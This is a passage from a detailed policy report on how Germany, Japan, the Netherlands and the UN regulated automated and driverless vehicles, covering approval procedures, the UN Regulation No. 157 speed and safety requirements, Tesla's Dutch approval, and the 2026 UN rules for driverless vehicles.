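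The Bundesrat also wanted makers to bear strict liability in proportion to how much of the driving their systems did. The government replied that existing product liability law, which largely follows EU rules, was enough. The critics were partly right. By 2026, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste were reporting that insurers who had paid victims often struggled to recover the money from makers, because software faults are hard to prove and access to the data is limited. Victims still get paid, but a maker may escape part of the cost of its mistakes, which weakens its incentive to avoid them. A new EU directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product and should make claims against makers easier.

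Peter Büttgen, from the federal data protection commissioner's office, told the committee that the draft's data rules left unclear which data the car would store and when they had to be deleted. The Bundesrat wanted more data, and feared that even a maximum storage period of three years was too short for investigating deaths. The Social Democrats saw the cut to six months as a victory for consumers. The exception for accidents largely addresses the Bundesrat's concern.

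### Audi's unused system and Mercedes' approval

Audi presented a new A8 in July 2017, three weeks after the German law took effect, and announced that it would be the first production car with Level 3 automation. Its traffic jam pilot was meant to drive at up to 60 km/h on motorways with a barrier between the carriageways. Audi sold the A8 but never switched the system on for customers. *Don't grab the wheel* (Blair, 2020) reported in April 2020 that regulation was still holding back the car's self-driving features in Japan and elsewhere. Later that month, Audi gave up on the system for that generation of the A8, citing the lack of a legal framework. Two months later, WP.29 adopted UN Regulation No. 157, which had the same 60 km/h speed limit.

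The missing rule was probably not the whole explanation. The German government's review of the law, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), found that Germany had not registered a single car with functions that qualified under section 1a. As far as the government knew, no maker had applied for approval, and none had used the EU exemption, which had been available the whole time. It suggested that makers had needed a lot of time to develop the technology and keep up with changing technical requirements. It isn't clear from the record whether Audi had a nearly finished system and no good way to get it approved, or used the missing rule as an excuse for a system that wasn't ready.

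In December 2021, the KBA approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the first system to gain approval under UN Regulation No. 157. *Mercedes meets legal requirements for L3 driving on German roads* (Butcher, 2021) reports that the system could drive at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic on 13,191 km of German motorway, and that Mercedes planned to extend it to other countries as their laws allowed. Before the approval, Germany's 2017 law had no practical effect. Germany gained some publicity from it, and its carmakers knew early what traffic law would require of them, but no maker could use the law to sell a car that failed the later UN standard.

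The German government also had little power to write a weaker vehicle standard. EU law already covered ordinary cars, and the government acknowledged that this left it no room for national technical rules. To speed things up, it had to work through international rule-making in Geneva, where it helped promote the lane-keeping rule and then proposed raising the rule's speed limit to 130 km/h.

### The Act on Autonomous Driving of 2021

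The EU had no technical rules for driverless vehicles until August 2022, so Germany wrote its own. Its Act on Autonomous Driving took effect on 28 July 2021, according to Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021). The act covers vehicles that can drive without a driver "within a defined operating area" (Library of Congress translation, 2021). These could be buses on a fixed route, vans running between two warehouses, or cars that park themselves.

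An operator needs three permissions, which Future Transport-News' *German government announces new regulations for autonomous vehicles* sets out in order:

1. The KBA grants an operating licence for the vehicle with its driverless function.
2. The responsible authority, normally one belonging to the state concerned, approves the operating area.
3. The registration office registers the vehicle for road traffic.

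Each vehicle must also have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the driverless function or approve a manoeuvre but doesn't steer. If a delivery lorry blocks a driverless bus's lane and the bus would have to cross a solid line to get round it, the bus stops in a safe place, turns on its hazard lights and sends the supervisor a possible manoeuvre and data about the situation. The supervisor can approve the manoeuvre, but the bus must still check it and stay put if it would endanger anyone. If the radio link fails, the bus must bring itself to a safe stop.

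According to the presentation *German regulatory framework and provisions* (June 2024), Germany introduced the supervisor to satisfy the Vienna Convention and a 2018 resolution by WP.1, the UN forum on traffic law, particularly the requirements on deactivating the vehicle. A country trying to attract companies with light rules could have waited for the convention to change, but Germany required every operator to pay for a supervisor.

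The act also requires the vehicle to put human life ahead of property, and forbids it to weigh one person's life against another's by personal characteristics. The keeper has to maintain the vehicle and check it before departure each day. The maker has to assess the risks and show that it has protected the electronics from attack. In comments published by the Deutscher Bundestag in 2021, the Bundesrat wanted the act to state that driverless vehicles must clear the way for emergency services and follow hand signals from police officers. This concern is sensible, because a failure that a city can manage with one bus would be unmanageable with fifty near a fire.

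Germany's transport ministry (BMV) announced that the country would be the first to bring driverless vehicles "from research into everyday life". That was wrong, because Waymo's driverless taxis were already running in Phoenix. The Bundesregierung's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice* claimed more narrowly that Germany was the first country to permit driverless vehicles in regular operation nationwide, which is defensible because American permission came from individual states. The carmakers' association, VDA (2021), similarly argued that no other nation or region had created a complete legal framework.

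Yet the German transport ministry (BMV) also described the act as "an interim solution until internationally harmonised provisions enter into force". The two statements are consistent if Germany wanted its law to serve as a model for the international one. The federal government said that Germany, as an exporting nation, has a strong economic interest in international rules. A German licence for driverless operation, unlike a UN approval, is valid only in Germany.

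Passing its law first brought Germany almost none of the industry it had hoped to win. The transport ministry had aimed for regular service by 2022, but on 27 April 2026 the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) told the Bundestag's research service that no vehicle in Germany held a Level 4 operating licence. All the driverless projects until then had been trials. The research service found that studies and companies named the lack of harmonised international rules as the biggest obstacle, since a vehicle that makers can't sell abroad in large numbers is too expensive to develop for Germany alone. The EU's rules of August 2022 hadn't solved this problem, because they allowed only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year.

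Germany's 2021 act required more on operation than UN Regulation No. 185, the rule for driverless vehicles that WP.29 adopted in June 2026, because the act's requirements for an approved area and a human supervisor go beyond what a type-approval rule normally covers. The requirements for the vehicle itself are harder to compare. The UN rule relies on a safety case and an audit of how the maker manages safety, while the German act mainly lists what the vehicle must be able to do. A careless maker might find a list easier to satisfy, but no vehicle had completed the German procedure by April 2026, so there was no approval to check for laxity.

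### Japan changes both laws together

Japan is outside the EU, so unlike Germany it could write a national vehicle standard for ordinary cars where no UN rule existed. In 2019 its parliament amended two laws. Changes to the Road Traffic Act, which the police administer, allowed the driver to look away from the road. Changes to the Road Transport Vehicle Act, which the transport ministry administers, made automated driving systems a regulated part of the car. Both sets of changes took effect in April 2020.

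Japan's rules for drivers closely resemble Germany's. Using an automated driving system still counts as driving, so there is always a driver in law. The driver may look at a phone or screen only while the car is within the conditions the ministry has set for the system, and only if able to take over immediately. Sleeping and drinking alcohol remain illegal. The car must have a working recorder, and the police can ask for its data.

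The ministry issued a vehicle safety standard on 31 March 2020. The system must work only within its approved conditions and monitor whether the driver can respond. It must warn the driver before it reaches its limits, keep driving until the driver takes over, and bring the car to a safe stop if the driver does not. It must also resist hacking and record takeover requests and when it was switched on and off. The recorder keeps these data for six months or 2,500 events.

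The ministry approved Honda's Legend under this standard on 11 November 2020. The car's Traffic Jam Pilot system worked only on motorways in heavy traffic. It could start below about 30 km/h and keep running up to about 50 km/h, under the UN limit of 60 km/h. Honda reported that it simulated about ten million traffic situations and drove 1.3 million km of motorway tests. It began leasing the car in March 2021 and made only 100. The approval came seven months after the law took effect, compared with four and a half years in Germany. Japan was probably faster largely because it could write the missing vehicle standard itself.

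Japan's standard is the best candidate for a race in either country. Japan adopted it three months before WP.29 adopted the international one, with a national champion ready to use it and a target of summer 2020, when Tokyo was due to host the Olympics. Yet the standard doesn't seem to have been weak. The German government, which had no obvious reason to flatter a direct competitor's law, found that Japan's technical specifications essentially matched the criteria that WP.29 adopted in June 2020. Its review was a short summary rather than a line-by-line comparison, and Japan's standard was more general in places.

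The complaints in Japan also suggested that lax rules were not the concern. Foreign carmakers feared that Japan would write peculiar rules before the UN agreed on common ones, and that their cars would then fail to comply. Blair quoted Makoto Onodera of the importers' association, who wanted Japan to harmonise its rules once WP.29 had finished. The European Business Council in Japan asked the government to share information in good time and give importers the same opportunities as domestic makers. Japan's police also appeared to want cars to store more data than the EU's protocol required. In reply, BMW Japan's Takeshi Sato said that Japan had "no intention of establishing any unique requirements", but conceded that countries might interpret common rules differently.

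Sato was broadly right about where Japan was heading. In December 2020 Japan brought UN Regulation No. 157 into its own safety standards, and by January 2023 the regulation was in use in both Japan and the EU, according to MarkLines' *Autonomous Driving Regulations Status and Trends* (2023). Japan had good reason to give up its separate approach, because mutual recognition didn't extend to approvals under a purely Japanese standard. The fast procedure that worked for 100 leased Hondas was therefore of little use to an export industry.

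### Japan's permits for driverless services

Japan wanted driverless vehicles mainly for rural transport. The population is ageing, bus companies can't find enough drivers, and many older people in the countryside have given up driving. An amendment to the Road Traffic Act that took effect in April 2023 allows a company to run a Level 4 service with a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The transport ministry must approve the vehicle separately.

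The applicant submits a plan that covers the route, the operating conditions and what staff will do after a crash. The commission consults the local mayor, and the service must benefit local residents. A trained person must supervise the vehicle from on board or from a control room. As in Germany, a named person still has duties even though the vehicle has no driver in the ordinary sense.

The first permit went to a service in Eiheiji, a small town in Fukui prefecture, in May 2023. Its carts carry a handful of passengers along about 2 km of a former railway line at 12 km/h. That October, one of them touched a parked bicycle. The operator suspended the service for five months and resumed it in March 2024, after changing how the carts detect obstacles.

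Progress has been much slower than the government planned. In April 2020, Blair reported that Japan was aiming for Level 4 in restricted areas that summer, so the first permit came almost three years late. The government later aimed to have driverless services in about 50 places by the financial year 2025, and in more than 100 by 2027. By the spring of 2025, fewer than ten had approval for Level 4. Officials could have tried to meet the target by waiving the consultation with mayors or the requirement for a supervisor, but they kept both and missed the target.

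Japan's permit system came three years before UN Regulation No. 185. Like the German act, it adds conditions on local operation that a vehicle rule doesn't cover. The ministry could still approve a vehicle on less evidence than the UN now expects, and it may well have done so for a cart on a closed railway line. A cart at 12 km/h needs less evidence than a taxi in city traffic, so this would be a weakness only if Japan applied the same standard to faster vehicles on busier roads.

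## The first UN rule on conditional automation and how it changed

Germany's traffic law relied on UN Regulation No. 157 before the regulation existed, and Japan adopted the regulation soon after writing its own national standard. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways, at up to 60 km/h in the version that WP.29 adopted in June 2020 and at up to 130 km/h since January 2023. Germany proposed the increase, and a German carmaker, Mercedes-Benz, held the first approval. The increase looks like a race to the bottom because it more than doubled the speed limit and Germany's own industry stood to gain, but whether it was one depends on what else changed in the rule.

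### From switching on to a safe stop

The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows the system to drive only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. To switch it on, the driver must be in the driver's seat, belted and able to take over. The system can be switched on only if the data recorder is working, the road and weather are suitable, and the car has checked itself for faults. It is off each time the driver starts the engine.

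Once the system is on, the car keeps checking the driver. If the seat is empty for more than a second, or the belt comes undone, the car issues a transition demand. It must also treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls.

Suppose a driver falls asleep at 60 km/h, and the car's checks take as long as the rule permits.

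1. After 30 seconds, the car has too few signs that the driver is available and starts a warning.
2. After another 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. If a film is playing on the dashboard screen, it stops. (The car has no power over the phone in the driver's hand.)
3. Within 4 seconds of the demand, the car must make it more insistent and add something the driver can feel, such as a vibration.
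4. Ten seconds after the demand began, at the earliest, the car starts the minimal risk manoeuvre. It turns on the hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s².

At that rate the car takes about four more seconds to stop, after travelling roughly 950 m with its driver asleep. The system is still driving the whole time, so this is less alarming than it sounds. After the stop the system switches itself off, and the driver can't use it again without restarting the engine.

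The ten seconds the driver has to respond are of little use in a sudden emergency. When the car knows that its motorway exit is coming, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the exit if nobody responds. When it meets something unexpected, such as a load fallen from a lorry, it must ask as soon as it detects the obstacle. But at 60 km/h a car covers 167 m in ten seconds, and the rule requires its sensors to see only 46 m ahead. The car would usually reach the load before the driver has to respond, so it must be able to stop by itself. The rule explicitly requires this for stationary vehicles, stationary people and blocked lanes, at every speed at which the system operates.

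A driver taking back control normally has to be holding the steering wheel when the system switches off, and the car may not change to a Level 2 mode that keeps steering. Otherwise the driver could easily think the car was still driving itself.

The recorder logs when the system switches on and off, when and why it issues a transition demand, and when it makes an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to one second, and the software version. These entries are usually enough to establish whether the person or the system was driving. They don't show what the sensors detected or why the software made a mistake, which an insurer needs to know to recover money from the maker. The UN list also omits the car's position, which German law requires.

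### The audit

Track tests can't cover everything that happens on a motorway, so approval also depends heavily on an audit. The maker gives the authority a description of the system, its limits and its safety concept, which is the set of measures meant to keep the system safe whether or not something fails. It must also declare that the system is free from unreasonable risks. The maker keeps its detailed hazard analysis, which may contain trade secrets, but must let the authority inspect it.

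The authority, or a testing body acting for it, then makes spot checks. It picks some of the hazards and checks that the maker's argument about them makes sense and that the car matches the documents. It tests the car on a track and in real traffic, and simulates a fault in at least one component. Simulations can help with situations that are too difficult to stage but can't replace the physical tests.

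The audit also covers the company, which must show that it has working procedures for design, testing and fixing faults, that people outside the process check these procedures regularly, and that it will monitor its cars after selling them. If a car is in a serious incident while the system is driving, the company must report the incident to the authority.

This audit is an early form of the safety case that later became the core of the UN rule for driverless vehicles. It also gives the authority a good deal of discretion.

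### Following distances and cars that cut in

Some requirements leave very little discretion. At up to 60 km/h, the rule sets the distance to the car in front by multiplying the speed by a minimum time gap. At 60 km/h, which is 16.67 m/s, the time gap is 1.6 seconds:

16.67 m/s × 1.6 s = 26.7 m.

The time gap shrinks at lower speeds. At 30 km/h it is 1.3 seconds, or 10.8 m. Doubling the speed from 30 to 60 km/h therefore multiplies the distance by about two and a half. Lorries and buses, which take longer to stop, need 40 m at 60 km/h.

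A car that cuts in can take away that distance in a moment. Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and a car doing 40 km/h moves into the gap in front of it. To avoid a crash, the automated car only has to slow down to the other car's speed, so what matters is the difference between the two speeds. Call it *v*. If the automated car takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a rate *a*, it closes in by *vt* during the delay and by *v*²/(2*a*) while braking. It avoids the other car if

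gap > *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

Dividing by *v* turns the gap into a time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to hit each other if neither changed speed:

time to collision > *v*/(2*a*) + *t*.

The UN rule uses this formula with a braking rate of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds. In the example, *v* is 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s, so the threshold is

5.56/12 + 0.35 = 0.81 seconds,

which corresponds to a gap of about 4.5 m. If the gap is any larger when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking, the automated car must avoid a collision. (The other car must hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then.)

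If the gap is only 4 m, a collision doesn't breach this clause. But the system still isn't allowed to switch itself off and leave the driver to deal with the situation, and the rule sets a more general standard for cases the formula doesn't cover.

### The competent and careful driver

Under that general standard, the system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could wherever the rule gives no specific requirement. An annex defines two versions of this driver numerically.

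The first driver can only brake. He perceives a possible cut-in once the other car has strayed more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. He then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach about three-quarters of the force of gravity. In the example above, the cars would get 6.4 m closer before he even began to brake. (That figure isn't directly comparable with the 4.5 m threshold, because his clock starts earlier, when the other car begins to drift.)

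The second driver anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to the risk, gently at first and at up to 6 m/s² if necessary. Anyone can download software that runs this version.

To use either one, an engineer simulates a cut-in with the model driver controlling the car. The crash counts as preventable if the model driver avoids it, and the automated system must then avoid it too. Otherwise it counts as unpreventable, although according to the annex an automated system might avoid some of these crashes.

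This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk, and a regulator can apply it before any crash statistics exist. Its weakness is that it doesn't require a system to do better than an alert person, even though radar and uninterrupted vision could probably let it avoid many crashes that such a person can't.

The text is also inconsistent about the benchmark. It defines unreasonable risk by comparison with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", but in the passage on validation, makers are asked to show that the system doesn't increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles in general. Those include vehicles driven by drunk people, so a lenient authority could accept a system that performs worse than a careful driver.

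### How the limit rose to 130 km/h

In September 2020 Germany proposed raising the speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h and letting the system change lanes. WP.29 had adopted the rule only three months earlier, and it would not come into force for another four months. No authority had yet approved a car under it.

Both proposals went to GRVA, the working party on automated vehicles. Its session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, describes the delegates of ten countries and the European Commission as "rather supportive". The ten were Austria, China, Denmark, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

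Switzerland opposed the higher speed. It was already revising its traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h and thought a change at that point would be counterproductive. Japan, Canada and the United States didn't support the proposals either, and referred to the framework document in which WP.29 had set its priorities for automated vehicles.

These objections concerned procedure and the order of work. The report doesn't record anyone arguing that 130 km/h was too dangerous, though such reports are short and may leave out a lot. Two of the sceptics, the United States and Canada, don't apply UN Regulations. Japan may have had a commercial reason to wait, since it was about to approve a Honda that could drive itself only up to about 50 km/h, but nothing in the report suggests this affected its position.

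GRVA acknowledged that it had other priorities, but several countries wanted to go ahead, and a special interest group took up the work with a British co-chair. In February 2021 the group planned to meet monthly and finish by September. Japan now supported the work but thought the timetable ambitious. The American delegate was willing to treat higher speeds and emergency lane changes as one project, but thought lane changes for convenience belonged with the group writing general requirements for automated vehicles. France raised the issue of tyres. Owners replace them, sometimes with winter tyres, so a car may brake differently from the one the authority tested.

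The group missed its deadline. Later in 2021 it produced a text based on Germany's, but GRVA did not decide on it, and delegates were still negotiating in January 2022. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), WP.29 adopted the amendment at its session of 20–24 June 2022. It came into force on 4 January 2023.

Germany therefore needed 21 months to get its higher limit into a common rule. EU law did not allow it to adopt the limit first and wait for others to follow. This is close to a situation in which governments cannot attract firms by being lenient, because no single government can grant the leniency.

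Once the amendment took effect, every country applying the regulation had to accept approvals under it, including Japan, despite its earlier doubts.

### Whether the higher speed came with weaker requirements

A car travelling at 130 km/h has nearly five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 60 km/h, so keeping the same requirements at the higher speed would in effect have lowered the safety standard. The original text was published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), and comparing it with the amended text gives mixed results.

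| Requirement | Original rule, up to 60 km/h | Amended rule, above 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the sensors must see | 46 m | 50 m at 70 km/h, rising to 150 m at 130 km/h |
| Stationary vehicle in the lane | Stop, at any permitted speed | The same |
| Pedestrian crossing in plain view | Avoid a collision, at any permitted speed | Reduce the chance of a collision |
| Distance to the car in front | Set by the rule, 26.7 m at 60 km/h | Set by the traffic rules of each country |
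| Stopping if the driver doesn't respond | In the car's own lane | The car must be able to change lanes to reach a safer place |

The most important new duty, in the last row, is that a car designed to drive itself above 60 km/h must be able to move to the hard shoulder or a slower lane when the driver doesn't respond. This requires sensors that watch the traffic behind it. Stopping in lane is a nuisance in a traffic jam, but it could easily kill someone on a motorway where everyone else is doing 130 km/h.

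The amendment also bars the car from forcing a vehicle approaching from behind to brake harder than 3 m/s² during an ordinary lane change of this kind. If the car detects no vehicle behind it, it must still allow for one approaching from just beyond the range of its sensors, at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. Some drivers exceed 160 km/h on stretches of German motorway without a speed limit.

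In *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022), the European motorcyclists' federation, FEMA, insisted that motorcycle safety must have "the highest priority" when automated cars change lanes at high speed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, WP.29 tightened the rule in June 2025 by 37 votes to none, restricting ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles.

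The new sensor requirement is stricter than the original but leaves the car less time to react. It assumes braking at 5 m/s². At that rate, a car doing 60 km/h stops in 28 m, so a range of 46 m leaves it 18 m, or slightly more than a second, to react. A car doing 130 km/h needs 130 m of its 150 m range to stop, and it covers the remaining 20 m in about half a second. That should be enough for a computer, since the cut-in formula allows only 0.35 seconds, and the car can brake harder on a dry road.

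The pedestrian requirement is the clearest case of a duty that WP.29 did not extend to higher speeds. The original rule required the car to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian at any speed at which the system could drive, and this wording would have applied at 130 km/h if WP.29 had kept it. The amended rule applies the duty only up to 60 km/h, and above that the car needs "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". The rule also bans the system from roads that allow pedestrians, but people do walk on motorways after a breakdown. A human driver at 130 km/h would often fail to stop for them too, which may be why the delegates considered this acceptable.

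The amended rule also sets no minimum distance to the car in front at speeds above 60 km/h. The car must keep any distance that national law specifies, but if the law requires only a safe distance, the tester has to decide what counts as safe.

The amendment allowed higher speeds but required a more capable car, and it kept the main requirements for driving at up to 60 km/h. That doesn't look like a race to the bottom, though it does look hasty. When WP.29 adopted the amendment, Honda had leased out 100 cars that could drive themselves in traffic jams, and the first Mercedes approval was six months old. Almost nobody had used such a system on the road at 60 km/h, let alone at 130, so the governments were relying on engineering arguments.

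WP.29 also extended the regulation to lorries, buses and coaches in November 2021, according to Future Transport-News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h*.

### What one approval leaves open

Each car must obey the traffic rules of the country it is driving in, and these vary between countries. France asked early on whether the system had to detect approaching emergency vehicles, as drivers in France must. According to GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA agreed in September 2020 that in principle it did, but that the term "approaching emergency vehicle" still needed a definition.

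The approval form handles national differences with a long list of countries. For each one, the maker can declare that somebody has assessed the system against the local traffic rules, and the form has a column for restrictions. A German authority can check how a car behaves on German motorways, but it cannot easily judge a declaration about Japan.

Mutual recognition also lets a maker choose which authority to approach, and two authorities could apply the same text and reach different conclusions. The formula for a cutting-in car gives the same answer everywhere, but a testing body must be satisfied that the maker's way of detecting an inattentive driver works. The authority chooses the exact conditions of many tests and how many hazards to spot-check.

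The rule has some protection against this. Auditors must be competent in the main international standards for vehicle electronics and software. The authority must notify the other countries of every approval and refusal, and the documents in its approval file are available on request. But the maker keeps its confidential analysis, so another country would find it hard to repeat the assessment.

The first makers of Level 3 cars applied to their home authorities, Mercedes in Germany and Honda in Japan, so they don't seem to have sought out a lenient authority. They may have applied at home only because those authorities knew them and had an interest in their success, which is a different reason to worry about leniency. There is much more public information about a Level 2 system whose maker applied abroad.

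### The Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance

The American carmaker Tesla took its most advanced driver assistance system to the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and components. The Netherlands makes few cars, so many of these approvals must go to foreign companies.

Tesla called the system Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It can drive in cities as well as on motorways. The driver may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road, and RDW states that a car with the system "is not self-driving".

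A UN rule for driver assistance, Regulation No. 171, already existed. For technology that the existing rules don't accommodate, Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows an exemption. This is the successor to the exemption that no German maker of Level 3 systems had used by the time the UN rule arrived. It works in stages:

- One country's authority grants an approval that is valid only in that country.
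- Other EU countries may accept it on their own territory.
- The first country asks the European Commission to extend the approval to the whole EU, and the member states vote. It needs the support of at least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.
- If the vote fails, all the national approvals lapse.

Tesla tried to speed up the approval with a public call to action. RDW replied that this would have "no impact whatsoever" on the schedule. It granted the approval on 10 April 2026.

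RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 18 months of assessment, over 3,000 hours of testing and more than 1,000 test runs by RDW itself. RDW also used data from cars that had driven 1.8 million km in Europe with the system, compared these cars with recent Teslas that didn't have it, and had its own experts review Tesla's statistics. After the approval, it required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. By June, nearly 40,000 cars in the Netherlands had driven about 24 million km with no "relevant incidents".

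If trained testers drove the test cars, they probably supervised the system more carefully than customers do, which would make it look safer. And 24 million km is too short a distance to reveal much about deaths, which are rare per kilometre in western Europe. The RDW also describes the system inconsistently, as safer than other driver assistance systems in one statement and "at least as safe" in the other.

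Outsiders can't settle the matter because the RDW treats much of the file as commercially sensitive. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, described the Dutch file as sealed, after two people had died in American crashes involving Teslas that had stopped in live lanes with driver assistance on. The RDW responds to such comparisons by saying that the European and American versions of the software differ. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check how much the difference matters.

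Other countries soon relied on the Dutch work. Lithuania accepted the approval in May, and Estonia, Denmark and Belgium also accepted it. Slovenia then became the sixth country to allow the system, without testing it, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD*. Finland approved it only in November, after Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, decided to assess the system's safety in Finnish conditions.

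In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, the European Transport Safety Council objected to the procedure itself. If the EU authorises an exemption, Article 40 requires the Commission to start adapting the general rules, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation No. 171. The committee's decision about one company's product therefore also affects the rules for everyone, and the committee makes it behind closed doors. This is a fair complaint, although WP.29 would still have to agree to any change in the UN rule.

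The larger countries were harder to persuade. The RDW presented its findings when the committee met on 5 May 2026, but the committee did not vote. EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (2026) reports that Nordic regulators had doubts about speeding, winter roads and the name "Full Self-Driving". France was also worried about speed, and about how well the car monitored its driver. It at first planned to vote against the system, then decided to run its own tests.

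Speeding was a reasonable concern because the version that the RDW first approved could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, or 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The driver would have been responsible for the offence, whereas a Level 3 system under Regulation No. 157 must itself obey the traffic rules.

On 3 November the RDW announced that it had approved Tesla's reduction of the speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Tesla also tightened its monitoring of drivers and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. It made these changes after pressure from France, Germany and other countries, according to *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026).

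France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. By then the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries, most of them small, had approved the system, and the EU vote was due on 15 December. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission was still requiring further safety changes before it would grant EU-wide approval.

The Dutch authority tested the system at length and still approved a speeding margin that larger countries would not accept. Those countries could insist on a lower margin because Tesla needed their votes. A maker with a Level 3 approval under Regulation No. 157 needs no further votes, so other governments have to rely on the text they agreed in advance and on whichever authority applied it.

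## The 2026 UN rules for driverless vehicles

UN Regulation No. 157 gives an approval authority some discretion, mainly over how many hazards it checks and how it judges the manufacturer's arguments about them. The rule for driverless vehicles that WP.29 adopted on 24 June 2026 gives it much more. The rule sets almost no numerical limits, and the manufacturer chooses the roads, speeds and weather its system is designed for. The manufacturer must argue that the system is safe enough in those conditions, and the authority must decide whether the argument is sound.

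### One text, two votes

WP.29 adopted the same technical requirements twice, because neither of its two treaties covers all the big car markets. CTV News reports that more than half of the parties to the 1958 Agreement voted on UN Regulation No. 185, all in favour. Thirteen members of the 1998 Agreement, including the United States, Canada and China, adopted a matching Global Technical Regulation.

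| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Vote on 24 June 2026 | Unanimous among those voting | 13 countries in favour |
| When it takes effect | Expected in January 2027 | When a country puts it into its own law |
| Who checks the vehicle | An approval authority, before sale | Whoever national law says, which may be the maker |
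| Must other countries accept the result? | Yes, if they apply the Regulation | No |

Regulation No. 185 is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) still called it a draft in a notice to the treaty's members dated 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, meaning at least 13 of about 60. Nobody voted against it in June, so that many objections seem unlikely, though any single country can still opt out or start later. François Guichard, the secretary of GRVA, told the news agency AFP that he expected it to enter into force in January 2027 and that a few manufacturers were "already in the starting blocks". UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a start date about a month after the June vote, which doesn't fit the objection period.

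The rule covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some very light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It isn't only for driverless vehicles. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rule distinguishes features that need a person ready to take over, as at Level 3, from features that don't. WP.29 also amended about 90 older Regulations so that they make sense for a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals.

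### One pedestrian, from the design office to the crash report

Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless taxi that will work in a city at up to 50 km/h. It has to deal with hazards such as a pedestrian in a dark coat stepping out from between parked cars at night. The requirements below come largely from the text that GRVA adopted in January 2026. Most later edits concerned numbering and wording, but some changed the provisions on fallback and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

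The company first needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding how to deal with them and checking that this was done. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft by the law firm Sidley, the system must cover the vehicle's whole life, from development to the years after sale, with regular internal and external audits. An auditor might ask who listed a pedestrian in a dark coat as a hazard, and whether that person can delay a launch. The procedures must also cover suppliers. If another firm makes the night camera, the taxi company has to tell that firm how far away the camera must detect a dark coat, and keep a record that it did. These audits examine the company and not how the taxi drives, so a well-organised company could pass even if its taxi brakes too late.

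The safety case, which consists of claims, arguments for them and evidence, is supposed to catch that. The company might claim that its taxi poses no unreasonable risk to people who step out at night, and argue that the taxi slows down beside parked cars until it can stop within the distance it can see. The evidence would include measurements of how far away the sensors detect dark clothing and how quickly the brakes respond on a wet road. If the sensors fail in heavy rain, the company has to exclude heavy rain from the operational design domain. Someone independent must review the case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most companies that make cars for the American market, complained that the draft didn't specify whether this reviewer must come from outside the company or what qualifications they need.

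The evidence must include results from simulation, a test track and real roads, because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. In simulation, a company can make a pedestrian step out in front of its taxi thousands of times, in different coats and at different distances. But if the simulated sensors detect a dark coat more easily than the real ones do, the results will be too optimistic. On a track, the company can send a dummy out in front of the real taxi and compare what happens with the simulation. Road tests show how the taxi copes with streets that weren't designed for it, but the company can't ask a real pedestrian to step out in front of the taxi.

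The authority therefore has to judge whether the simulation is believable as well as whether the taxi passed. The draft even required the company to document the qualifications of the staff who run the simulations. The authority may also run its own tests but doesn't have to.

Once the taxis are in service, the company must monitor them, investigate problems, report them to the authority and update its list of hazards with what it learns. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a paper on the UN's assessment method, argues that monitoring should give an early sign that a system is behaving differently from the one that passed the assessment. If a taxi hits a pedestrian, it must stay where it is unless a police officer or someone in a similar role directs it to move. Whether the company must report the crash as serious depends partly on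 whether the pedestrian needs medical attention.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation thought this threshold was far too low, since it might include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Including such cases would be a nuisance for the company, but minor injuries are useful information because deaths are so rare that a regulator who waits for them will learn about a problem late.

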